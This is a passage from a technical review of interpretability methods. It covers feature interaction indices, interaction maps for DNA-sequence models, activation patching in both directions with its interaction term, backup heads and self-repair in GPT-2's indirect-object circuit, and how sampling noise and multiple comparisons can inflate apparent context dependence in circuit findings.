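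*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) shows how this average can mislead. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three features are present. If the third is absent, the output is 1 only when both of the others are present, and their contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. If the third is present, either of the others is enough, and the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The average is zero for every pair. The contrast for all three features is −2, because adding the third feature lowers the pair's contrast by 2, but a researcher who scores only pairs will miss this interaction.

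*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes the opposite error. In its example, the output is 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. v(T) is the average output when only the bits in T are known. Knowing one or two bits leaves this average at ½, so no pair is informative without the third bit. The index still gives every pair a score of +¼ or −¼, depending on the output.

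| | Contrast without the third feature | Contrast with it | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three present | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Odd number of ones (output 1) | 0 | +½ | +¼ |

Other indices divide the credit differently. In the first example, the Shapley Taylor index gives ⅓ to each pair and nothing to single features. Tsai and colleagues' index, Faith-Shap, uses the coefficients of the best-fitting formula with terms for single features and pairs, and for this function it gives ⅓ to each feature and nothing to the pairs. They explain that the natural axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value for individual features don't determine a unique index for pairs. Their formula is a good choice for approximating the output, but no single number for a pair can express a contrast of +1 in one context and −1 in another, so conditional effects are needed for pairs too.

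### Deep feature interaction maps

Calculating these indices exactly takes too many runs for a DNA sequence of hundreds of letters. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, found a much cheaper approximation. Their deep feature interaction maps show how mutating one feature, the source, changes the attribution scores of all the others, the targets. A feature can be a letter or a whole motif. The procedure has three steps:

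1. Compute a saliency map for the original sequence X, using DeepLIFT or gradient times input.
2. Mutate the source s to get a new sequence X′, and compute its saliency map. To mutate a whole motif, they replace each of its letters with the average letter frequencies of the background.
3. Subtract the target's score in the second map from its score in the first.

$$\mathrm{FIS}(t \mid s) = C_t(X) - C_t(X')$$

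Here $C_t$ is the attribution of target t, summed over its letters if t is a motif, and FIS is the feature interaction score. If $C_t$ were exactly the drop in output from removing t, the FIS would equal the interaction contrast, because it would compare the effect of t with and without s. Attribution scores only approximate that drop, so the FIS of t given s can differ from the FIS of s given t, whereas the four-run contrast is the same in both directions.

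The interaction map takes less computation because each backward pass scores all targets at once. Mutating every pair of positions in a 1,000-letter sequence, with one replacement letter at each, requires 499,500 double mutants. The map requires only 1,001 backward passes, one for the original sequence and one for each mutated source. Trying all three replacement letters raises these numbers to about 4.5 million and 3,001.

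Greenside and colleagues first tested the method on a network whose interactions they knew. They generated 60,000 random sequences of 200 letters. A third contained the motif for the protein ELF1, a third the motif for SIX5, and a third both. They labelled only the sequences with both motifs positive. They also scattered motifs for two other proteins, AP1 and TAL1, at random through all three groups. The network classified new sequences perfectly, so it must have learned to require both ELF1 and SIX5. Only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 motifs had high interaction scores, and no other pair was statistically significant. The result was the same with both attribution methods.

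They then trained a network to predict where GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1 bind in a human blood-cell line. Experiments had already shown that GATA1 and TAL1 bind together. The network's interaction scores for these two motifs were significantly higher when they were within 20 letters of each other than at any greater distance (p < 10⁻¹⁶), although some pairs interacted strongly as far as 70 letters apart. Only 5% of the 271,740 pairs in the analysis were within 20 letters, and 78% were 100 to 200 letters apart. An average over all of them would therefore mostly describe pairs that interact weakly, so pair scores still need to be sorted by position.

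The method has also been useful for single-letter genetic variants. For each of five proteins, variants known to alter its binding in human cells had stronger interactions with nearby letters than control variants did. In one case, changing an A to a G removed the importance of an entire motif for the protein JUND.

Another experiment examined how the letters on either side of a fixed motif affect the binding of a yeast protein, Cbf1. The map of absolute interaction scores averaged over the 5,000 sequences with the strongest binding showed several strong interactions, including one between a T just before the motif and an A just after it. The same average over the 5,000 sequences with the weakest binding was uniformly low. A published interaction map, like an average attribution score, may therefore be specific to the sequences used to compute it.

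Greenside and colleagues warn that any fault in the attribution method carries over to the interaction scores, and recommend using more than one method. Researchers still measure such interactions. For example, *CROP*, a model of the mutations that follow gene editing, measures how changing one DNA letter alters the effects of mutations elsewhere in the sequence.

Ullah and Ben-Hur (2021), in *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features*, avoided the extra passes by building a network with an attention layer and reading interactions from its attention weights. Their method, SATORI, was 8 to 20 times faster than computing feature interaction scores and reported most of the same interactions. Of the 15 interactions with the highest feature interaction scores, SATORI found 12 in the GATA1 and TAL1 data, 14 in data from human promoters (the regions where genes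 begin) and all 15 in data from *Arabidopsis*.

The agreement is reassuring because attention weights alone don't prove an effect on the output, while feature interaction scores depend on it. Ullah and Ben-Hur also take the agreement as evidence that the interactions are biologically relevant, which is less convincing because both methods describe what a network has learned and could agree on an interaction that isn't real. Databases of known interactions are a more independent check. Of the 123 interacting pairs that SATORI found in human promoters, 4 appeared in one database and 9 in another. Both numbers are significantly higher than expected by chance, but most of the pairs remain unconfirmed.

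### Averaging interaction maps over sequences

Umarov, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ReFeaFi*, measured interactions with actual double mutations. Their network predicts promoters and enhancers from DNA. For each pair of positions in a sequence, they recorded the change in the network's score after removing both letters, minus the sum of the changes after removing each letter separately:

$$V(i,j) = \delta_{ij} - \delta_i - \delta_j$$

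where δ is the change. Apart from its sign, this is the interaction contrast. If two letters belong to the same motif, for example, removing either one might destroy the motif and cost 1 point. Removing both also costs 1, so V is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Each sequence produces its own grid of values, called a pair dependency map. Averaging these maps over sequences can cancel or dilute interactions, just as it can with single scores. If two positions cooperate in half of the promoters and substitute for each other in the rest, the average map may show nothing. Umarov and colleagues therefore sorted the maps into ten clusters with k-means before averaging, and displayed the two largest.

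The promoter clusters showed strong interactions between the transcription start site and several known promoter elements, including the TATA box upstream and the DPE downstream. In enhancers, the interactions were spread more evenly over the 40 letters on either side of the start site. Clustering made this difference especially easy to see.

The DPE result shows why pairs can be worth measuring. When Umarov and colleagues replaced DPE motifs with random letters, the average promoter score hardly changed. But their pair maps suggest that the DPE still contributes in combination with the start site, at least in some promoters. However, they didn't test whether ten clusters described the maps better than some other number, and the two largest clusters may not represent the rest.

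Some apparent interactions may also come from the output scale, because the network's final layer produces values very close to 0 or 1. Greenside and colleagues avoided this problem by using logits.

Earlier studies had reported an interaction between the proteins JUND and BATF. Umarov and colleagues compared the interaction between the two proteins' motifs with the interaction between JUND motifs and random locations of the same length, and found a highly significant difference (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹). A test like this is easier to interpret than an average map because researchers choose the pair in advance and compare it with a control.

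### Pairing input letters with output positions

Some networks predict a whole profile, such as how accessible the DNA is at every position, instead of one number. An ordinary saliency map combines a letter's effects on the entire profile into a single score. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert et al., 2026) separates these effects with a method called PISA, for pairwise influence by sequence attribution. PISA applies an attribution method to each output position, producing a grid in which $P_{i \to j}$ is the contribution of input letter i to the predicted signal at position j.

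PISA pairs an input with an output, which prevents effects from cancelling across the profile. For example, if a motif lowers the signal by 3 at its own position and raises it by 1.5 on each side, its total effect is zero and an ordinary saliency map may not show it, but PISA shows the decrease and both increases. Despite its name, PISA doesn't measure interactions between two input patterns.

McAnany and colleagues found such a case in a fruit-fly enhancer. A repeat of the letters C and A produced a dip in predicted accessibility about 50 letters wide, with slightly higher accessibility on either side. The ordinary saliency map for the total signal showed nothing at the repeat. When they mutated 712 of these repeats across the genome, the dip flattened but the total signal hardly changed.

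The motif for the protein Zelda has a similar mixed effect on a chemical mark found near active enhancers. It lowers the predicted level of the mark at the centre of the enhancer and raises it on both sides, over about 2,000 DNA letters. Mutating 325 Zelda motifs weakened both effects.

PISA also shows how far a motif's influence extends. In a model of protein binding in mouse stem cells, the combined motif for Oct4 and Sox2 affected binding over about 150 letters, while Nanog motifs acted only locally. Local effects can also come from the laboratory method. The enzymes used in these experiments cut DNA more readily at certain letters. This bias appears in the grid as a narrow diagonal band because each letter mainly affects the signal close to it. An ordinary map mixes this artefact with the effects of real motifs.

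To study how context changes a motif's influence, McAnany and colleagues had to combine these position-by-position predictions with insertions. They placed a motif for the yeast protein Abf1 at every position around one gene and predicted how it would move nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around. At one position, the effect extended mainly to the left. Sixty DNA letters further along, it was weak, and sixty letters beyond that, it extended mainly to the right. Averaging over these positions could have made the motif appear to act equally in both directions, even though something in the surrounding sequence was blocking its influence on one side.

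### How much spacing matters

If interactions depend strongly on the arrangement of motifs, researchers need to score each pair of motifs separately at each spacing. Malina, Cizin and Knowles (2022), in *Deep mendelian randomization*, provide some evidence against such a strong dependence. They studied BPNet, a network that predicts the binding of four proteins (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) in mouse stem cells, and asked how much the predicted binding of one protein affects that of another.

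Their method is named after a technique that uses genetic differences between people as natural experiments. They changed each letter of a DNA region in turn and recorded the change in predicted binding for both proteins. They then kept the mutations that clearly affected the first protein's binding and estimated how much the second protein's binding changed per unit of change in the first. For example, if mutations that lower Oct4 binding by 1 typically lower Nanog binding by 0.5, the estimated effect of Oct4 on Nanog is 0.5. Finally, they combined the estimates from 2,000 regions.

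Repeating the analysis for motif pairs at different distances showed that spacing had some influence in this model. But the effect tended to vary much less between spacings than between pairs of proteins.

This doesn't contradict the result for GATA1 and TAL1. With more than 270,000 pairs, Greenside and colleagues could detect even a modest difference between distances, and a small p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. The two studies also examined different proteins. Malina and colleagues grouped distances into ranges, so a pattern that rises and falls within a range, like the sawtooth in the plant networks, would average out.

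Context may still be important, because the estimates varied widely between regions. For example, Oct4 and Sox2 had strong positive effects on Nanog on average, but the typical range across regions included zero. Spacing evidently doesn't explain most of this variation, which might come from other proteins, motif strength or errors in the estimates. The result supports identifying a motif's partners before dividing the data by distance.

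### The cost of larger groups

The examples with three features are a reason to measure larger groups, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. One hundred words form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. A full contrast for five words also adds and subtracts 32 outputs. If each output has an independent error with variance σ², the contrast has an error variance of 32σ².

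Current methods rely on most of these interactions being negligible. *SPEX* (2025) describes a model's output on partly masked inputs with a Fourier transform, a sum of terms that each depend on one set of words:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\, F(T)$$

Here S is the set of words left unmasked, and F(T) is the strength of the term for the set T. *SPEX* searches for the few large terms without testing every set. The transform is also less sensitive to noise than contrasts between individual outputs. Finding interactions of up to five words in a 100-word input still takes about 20,000 runs, which is a lot of computation for a large model.

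*ProxySPEX*, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They noticed that important interactions usually build on smaller ones. On average, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one element from an important interaction were also important. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on randomly masked copies of an input, trains a large set of small decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and reads the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the quality of the imitation.

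Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images. It predicted the models' outputs on masked inputs about 15–25% better on average than a method that scores each feature separately, and it kept improving with more runs after the simpler method had stopped. Removing the features ProxySPEX identified as influential also changed the output more. These results are good evidence that the models use interactions and that a fairly small number of them explain much of the behaviour. The same approach works for interactions between attention heads.

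Keeping all the important terms lets a researcher calculate the contrast for a pair in any context. In the example where at least two of three features must be present, the Fourier terms for pairs are zero, but the single and three-way terms together reproduce both the +1 and the −1. However, the decision trees may miss an interaction that doesn't build on smaller ones. If the output is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1, no first or second split helps to predict it, so there is little to guide the trees' early splits toward those bits. ProxySPEX also explains one input at a time, so a general claim requires combining results across inputs.

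*BaGGLS* (Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions across a whole dataset of DNA sequences. It starts with attribution scores for each motif and fits a regression with terms for single motifs and pairs. Because 755 motifs form 284,635 possible pairs, the method drops rare pairs and assumes that most of the remaining terms are zero. In a test on artificial sequences containing the two halves of a known motif, the correct pair ranked among the top 20 of 1,500 terms in 82.7% of 225 trials. But the regression has only one coefficient for each pair, so two motifs that cooperate in some sequences and compete in others could still get a coefficient near zero.

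## The case for measuring interactions between model components

Components inside a model can interact just as input patterns do, and the same four runs measure the interaction. Interactions also affect scores for individual components. Patching changes one component's activation but leaves the surrounding components in place, so the result depends partly on them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue that activation patching therefore measures a component's own effect plus an interaction with the rest of the model.

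### Noising and denoising

Activation patching can run in two directions. Noising puts a component's counterfactual activation into the clean run, and denoising puts its clean activation into the counterfactual run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In the earlier either-or example, noising misses both inputs and denoising finds both. If the model needs the two inputs together, the results are reversed.

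The two directions use four runs in total. Write Y(r, m) for the output when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and the component has its activation from prompt m, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the counterfactual one. Then

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

Noising measures the NIE, or natural indirect effect, and denoising measures the PIE, or pure indirect effect. (Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable.) INT is the interaction contrast between the component and the rest of the model. Since it equals the first difference minus the second,

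$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$$

Here are two invented components, with the logit difference as the output:

| | Y(1,1) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(0,0) | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a substitute | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs a partner | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

Restoring the first component to the counterfactual run adds 2, but removing it from the clean run subtracts only 0.5, because another part of the model produces most of the same effect. Restoring the second component alone adds nothing, but removing it from the clean run subtracts 2.

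Calling the PIE the component's "own" effect is partly a convention. The PIE is the component's effect when the rest of the model runs on the counterfactual prompt, and the NIE is its effect when the rest runs on the clean prompt. Both are conditional effects, and a researcher who wants to know what would happen if the component failed on the actual prompt needs the NIE, including the interaction. The more serious problem is that noising alone cannot show whether an NIE of 0.5 comes from a weak component or from a strong one with a substitute.

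### Why every component has a bypass

In a transformer, each layer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Every component therefore has a bypass, a path by which information reaches later layers without passing through that component. For an attention head, the bypass carries the earlier contents of the stream and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. These keep their original values when researchers patch the head.

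A bypass doesn't produce an interaction by itself. If everything after the head were linear, the effects of the head and its bypass would simply add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component's output and in its bypass between the two prompts, and H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the rest of the computation. For example, suppose the output is the square of the stream, which starts at 0, and that the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The interaction is 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4, which is the second derivative, 2, times 1 times 2. It would be smaller if the counterfactual prompt were more like the clean one, because both changes would shrink.

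Some common test models hardly have this problem. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was practically zero for every component and input. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still have trouble with a trained model.

### Patching several components at once

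Researchers usually score components one at a time and then use the scores to choose a set, such as a circuit. To describe what happens when they ablate a set C, let Y(C) be the output on the clean prompt after every component in C has received its counterfactual activation, and Y(∅) the output with nothing patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

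In words, the effect of ablating a set is the sum of the effects of ablating each component alone, plus one cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. For a pair,

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$$

Cross-interaction has the opposite sign convention to INT. It is positive when removing both components does more damage than the two separate removals combined, as when each can substitute for the other.

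In the Greater-Than task, for example, GPT-2 small has to complete a year. Ablating feedforward layer 1 lowers the model's score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum by a cross-interaction of 0.216. Earlier research described the first feedforward layers mainly as a chain, in which each relies on the ones before it. In a simple chain, the cross-interactions would be negative, because ablating one layer leaves the next with less to contribute. The positive value here suggests that layers 1 and 2 partly do the same job.

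On the indirect object task, scores for individual heads can be too high or too low. The NIEs of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit add up to 5.66, but ablating all 26 together lowers the logit difference by only 4.75 on average. Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers it by 3.68, which is less than ablating the circuit alone. The same was true for 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had reported a similar result for the connections between components.

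The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed. They therefore push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is working and towards the wrong name when it isn't. Scores measured in the intact model cannot reveal this change of sign.

A 26-head circuit has 325 pairs of heads and about 67 million groups of two or more, too many to check. To test whether their circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same subset of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining performance. The two stayed close when the subsets were random or were whole classes of heads. But a search for the subsets with the largest gaps found some of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so a few random subsets can easily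 miss the interactions that matter most.

### The heads of the indirect object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured NIE, PIE and INT for every head in GPT-2 small, using counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names. The table shows some of the results. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
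|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | +0.54 | +0.54 | 63 | 5 |
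| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | +0.37 | −1.25 | 144 | 144 |

Noising makes the heads that copy the correct name look unimportant. Head 9.9 has the largest PIE in the model, but the interaction cancels almost nine-tenths of it. Head 9.6 even appears harmful, because ablating it raises the logit difference. Noising also makes the four backup heads that behave most like name movers look less important, ranking them between 15th and 128th by NIE, although they rank between 4th and 12th by PIE. An automatic search based on noising could easily leave some of them out.

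Ranking by PIE instead would miss a different part of the circuit. The nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect the repeated name so that later heads can avoid it. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by PIE. The counterfactual prompt contains neither of the two names being scored, so even if the model avoids the right position, there is nothing useful to copy.

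The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.51 across all 144 heads, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Running both directions is therefore worthwhile even for a researcher who isn't interested in interactions.

INT can show that a head interacts with other components, but it doesn't identify them. The negative INT of the four backup heads suggests that they duplicate the name movers. If so, each should matter more when the name movers are removed. The NIE of head 10.6 does rise by 0.10, but the average change is at most 0.02 for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0. Little change was to be expected in head 9.0, since none of the name movers is in an earlier layer. Two backup heads with an INT close to zero change much more. The NIE of head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 rises from −0.36 to +0.24, so head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful.

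Two heads with a positive INT can also have different roles. Both the duplicate-token heads and the negative name movers interact with the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Removing a steering head makes the duplicate-token heads less useful and the negative name movers less harmful. These cross-interactions have opposite signs, which a single INT for each head doesn't show.

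### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022 when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suggested that the model had learned this robustness from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after removing whole layers of a larger model, and called it the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution in that study. All such compensation is now usually called self-repair.

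Some of the compensation for ablated name movers comes from components that stop opposing the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the negative name movers, which lower the logit of a token that the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the model predicts the correct name less strongly, so the negative name movers suppress it less. The backup heads instead compensate by attending more to the correct name.

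Self-repair can occur without any other component changing its behaviour. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) point to layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits. They estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. A negative INT is therefore not always evidence of a backup component.

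Redundancy also varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given an image that conflicts with what they learned in training, and identifies heads that promote the learned answer. In 85.5% of the cases where ablating all these heads changed Qwen-VL 7B's answer, ablating any single head left it unchanged. For PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find backups with fewer runs than testing every group. The researcher names a set of primary components, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head twice, once with the primary set in place and once without it, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the set is removed. This captures each head's combined interactions with the primary set, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number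 of heads.

In GPT-2 small, a score that involved removing the three name movers ranked a randomly chosen backup head from Wang and colleagues' list above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score measured only in the intact model did so 67% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight backup heads at their usual outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response matters.

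The high ranking is consistent with the finding that three of the backups barely respond. Gong and colleagues measured changes in the model's whole output distribution, not just in the two names, and a head can rank highly with a small gain if most others gain nothing. The method worked less well on other mechanisms. Its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It also requires the researcher to know which components to remove first.

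Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether self-repair is a response to damage at all. Instead of removing the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they shifted the heads' activations in steps from their clean values to their values on a prompt with the names exchanged. If λ is +1 at the clean end and −1 at the other, they found that a later head r contributes about

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

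Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed a roughly straight line with a negative slope γ, so their contributions rose steadily as the name movers' signal weakened. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen suddenly. This steady rise suggests that the compensating heads were already counteracting the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation only reveals this. Ahmad and colleagues tested the lines at intermediate steps between those used to fit them, so the results support a gradual response but not necessarily an exactly linear one.

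The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to the negative name mover 10.7, and the next steepest was only −0.13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that this head's NIE changes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are ablated, a larger change than for any of the backup heads. On this task, then, much of the apparent backup is probably one head reducing its negative contribution.

### The interaction term as a diagnostic

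Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against trying to remove the interaction from patching scores, because the PIE also misses some contributions and a full correction would require testing every combination of components. They propose reporting INT as a warning sign instead. A large INT means that a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, so the effect may well differ on another prompt.

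The warning takes little compute. Covering all 144 heads requires 290 runs per pair of prompts, compared with 145 for noising alone. The warning also helps in choosing what to examine next, because heads with a large INT are good candidates to ablate in groups.

A small INT does not rule out context dependence, because INT compares only two states of the model, one from the clean prompt and one from the counterfactual, and the component could behave differently in a third. Interactions with the bypass also don't account for all the variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than its mean, even though the PIE excludes INT. One reason is that a head's own activation changes from prompt to prompt.

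The warning is also easier to interpret on the indirect object task than it would be elsewhere, because researchers already knew what each group of heads did, largely from Wang and colleagues' work ablating them in groups. If a model spreads each function over many components, a single INT will mix several relationships.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, try to identify the relationships automatically by searching for one circuit with noising and another with denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as parts of an "and" arrangement, those found only by denoising as parts of an "or" arrangement, and those found by both as additive. This avoids testing combinations, but it will misclassify some additive connections if one search is stricter than the other. A head like 11.2, which changes from harmful to helpful, also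 doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

A more thorough approach is to measure a pair's interaction in every context and keep both extremes. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* does this for ten heads of the indirect object circuit, recording the strongest cooperation and the strongest redundancy for each pair. A pair that cooperates in one context and is redundant in another gets a high score for both, instead of an average near zero. But ten heads have 1,024 combinations, and every added head doubles the number. The extremes, like any maximum, also tend to grow as researchers test more contexts.

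INT and the cross-interactions are usually averaged over prompts too, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. When Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text, some heads appeared to be partly repaired on average, but the compensation on individual tokens ranged from far below the lost contribution to above it.

The same may be true of the backup heads that seem not to respond. When the name movers are ablated, the NIE of head 10.10 changes by −0.015 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.016. With 1,000 prompt pairs, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 between pairs, which is as large as the average gain of head 10.2, one of the clearest backups. Head 10.10 may therefore stand in for the name movers on some prompts and do the reverse on others. The average cannot show whether this variation depends on something systematic, such as the order of the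 names, or only on the random choice of names in each pair.

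## The case that much apparent context dependence is estimation noise

The effect of head 10.10 varies widely between prompts, but nobody has shown that it rises on one recognisable kind of prompt and falls on another. Sceptics suspect that many reported differences between contexts would disappear in new data. Scores for single occurrences are unreliable, and a researcher who compares enough contexts will find some that differ by chance. Several circuits may also perform a task equally well, so two searches can return different circuits even if the model works the same way in every context.

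Noise here comes from which prompts and replacement values a researcher happens to use. The exact effect of an ablation on one prompt, with one replacement value, has no measurement error, because a network gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input. If the effect differs between two prompts, something in the prompts or the replacement values must explain it. But a researcher can easily attribute the difference to context when, for example, the prompts in one context happen to contain more of the names that the model handles well.

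Approximate scores add errors of their own. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact scores across inputs is typically about half their mean, but Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of edge attribution patching scores often exceeds their mean. If an approximate score is proportional to the exact effect plus an independent error, then in those cases the exact effects contribute a variance of about a quarter of the squared mean, while the total variance is at least the squared mean. Error therefore makes up at least about three-quarters of the variance.

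However, the error may not be independent of context. Gradients understate an effect where the output is flat, and this could happen more often in some contexts than in others. The resulting difference would recur in every new dataset, so researchers can identify it as an error only by running exact ablations on some of the prompts.

### Twenty contexts with no real differences

Suppose a researcher sorts 500 occurrences into 20 contexts of 25. The true mean effect is the same in all of them, and single effects have a standard deviation of 1. Each context's estimated mean then has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the highest context mean will lie above the true value by about

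$$1.87 \times 0.2 \approx 0.37$$

Suppose a component's true contribution is the same in 20 contexts, and each estimate of it has independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.2. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates will then average 0.75 from noise alone. For two contexts picked in advance, the standard error of the difference is 0.28, so a gap of 0.75 would be about 2.6 standard errors, and an ordinary test would give p ≈ 0.008. That p-value is wrong here because the researcher picked the most extreme of 190 pairs after seeing the estimates.

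Finer contexts make the problem worse. If the researcher sorts the same 500 occurrences into 100 contexts of five, the highest mean will be about 1.1 above the true value. Searches inside networks involve far more than 100 comparisons. Haklay and colleagues' position-aware graph has about 593,000 edges for one IOI prompt. If no edge had an effect, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 30,000 false positives.

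*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this on BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the paper correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations reached p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. The paper deliberately omits a correction for the number of tests and says these correlations would probably not survive one.

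### Corrections and held-out data

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 contexts, each must reach p < 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so its mean must differ from the overall mean by 0.60 instead of 0.39. This lowers the chance that at least one of the 20 contexts passes from 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, to below 5%. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, is less strict and makes more sense when the aim is a list of contexts to investigate further.

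Corrections also make real effects harder to detect. If one context raises the effect by 0.5, its estimate will pass the uncorrected threshold about 71% of the time but the corrected one only 30% of the time. A difference that is not significant after correction may still be real, especially in a small sample.

Held-out confirmation avoids much of this loss. The researcher searches one set of occurrences for the most extreme context, then measures only that context in a second set, so there is only one test and no correction is needed. In the new data, the context's lead will be zero on average if it came from chance, no matter how many contexts the search covered, and around 0.5 if the context truly raises the effect by 0.5.

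This works only if the second set is independent of the first. If the same few names or templates appear in both, an effect specific to them will seem to replicate. Researchers should therefore hold out whole names or templates instead of random prompts.

Another option is to shuffle the context labels and repeat the entire search to see how large a difference it finds by chance. *The Dead Salmons* recommends such comparisons and notes that they don't need many runs. Twenty shuffles allow a p-value as low as 1/21, just under 0.05.

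### How much circuits change when the data change

Méloux and colleagues measured how sampling affects whole circuits. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. Their search method, EAP-IG, is a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. They repeated each search on 100 bootstrap datasets, made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

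They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

| | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all models and tasks | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Average where all three figures exist | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
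| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

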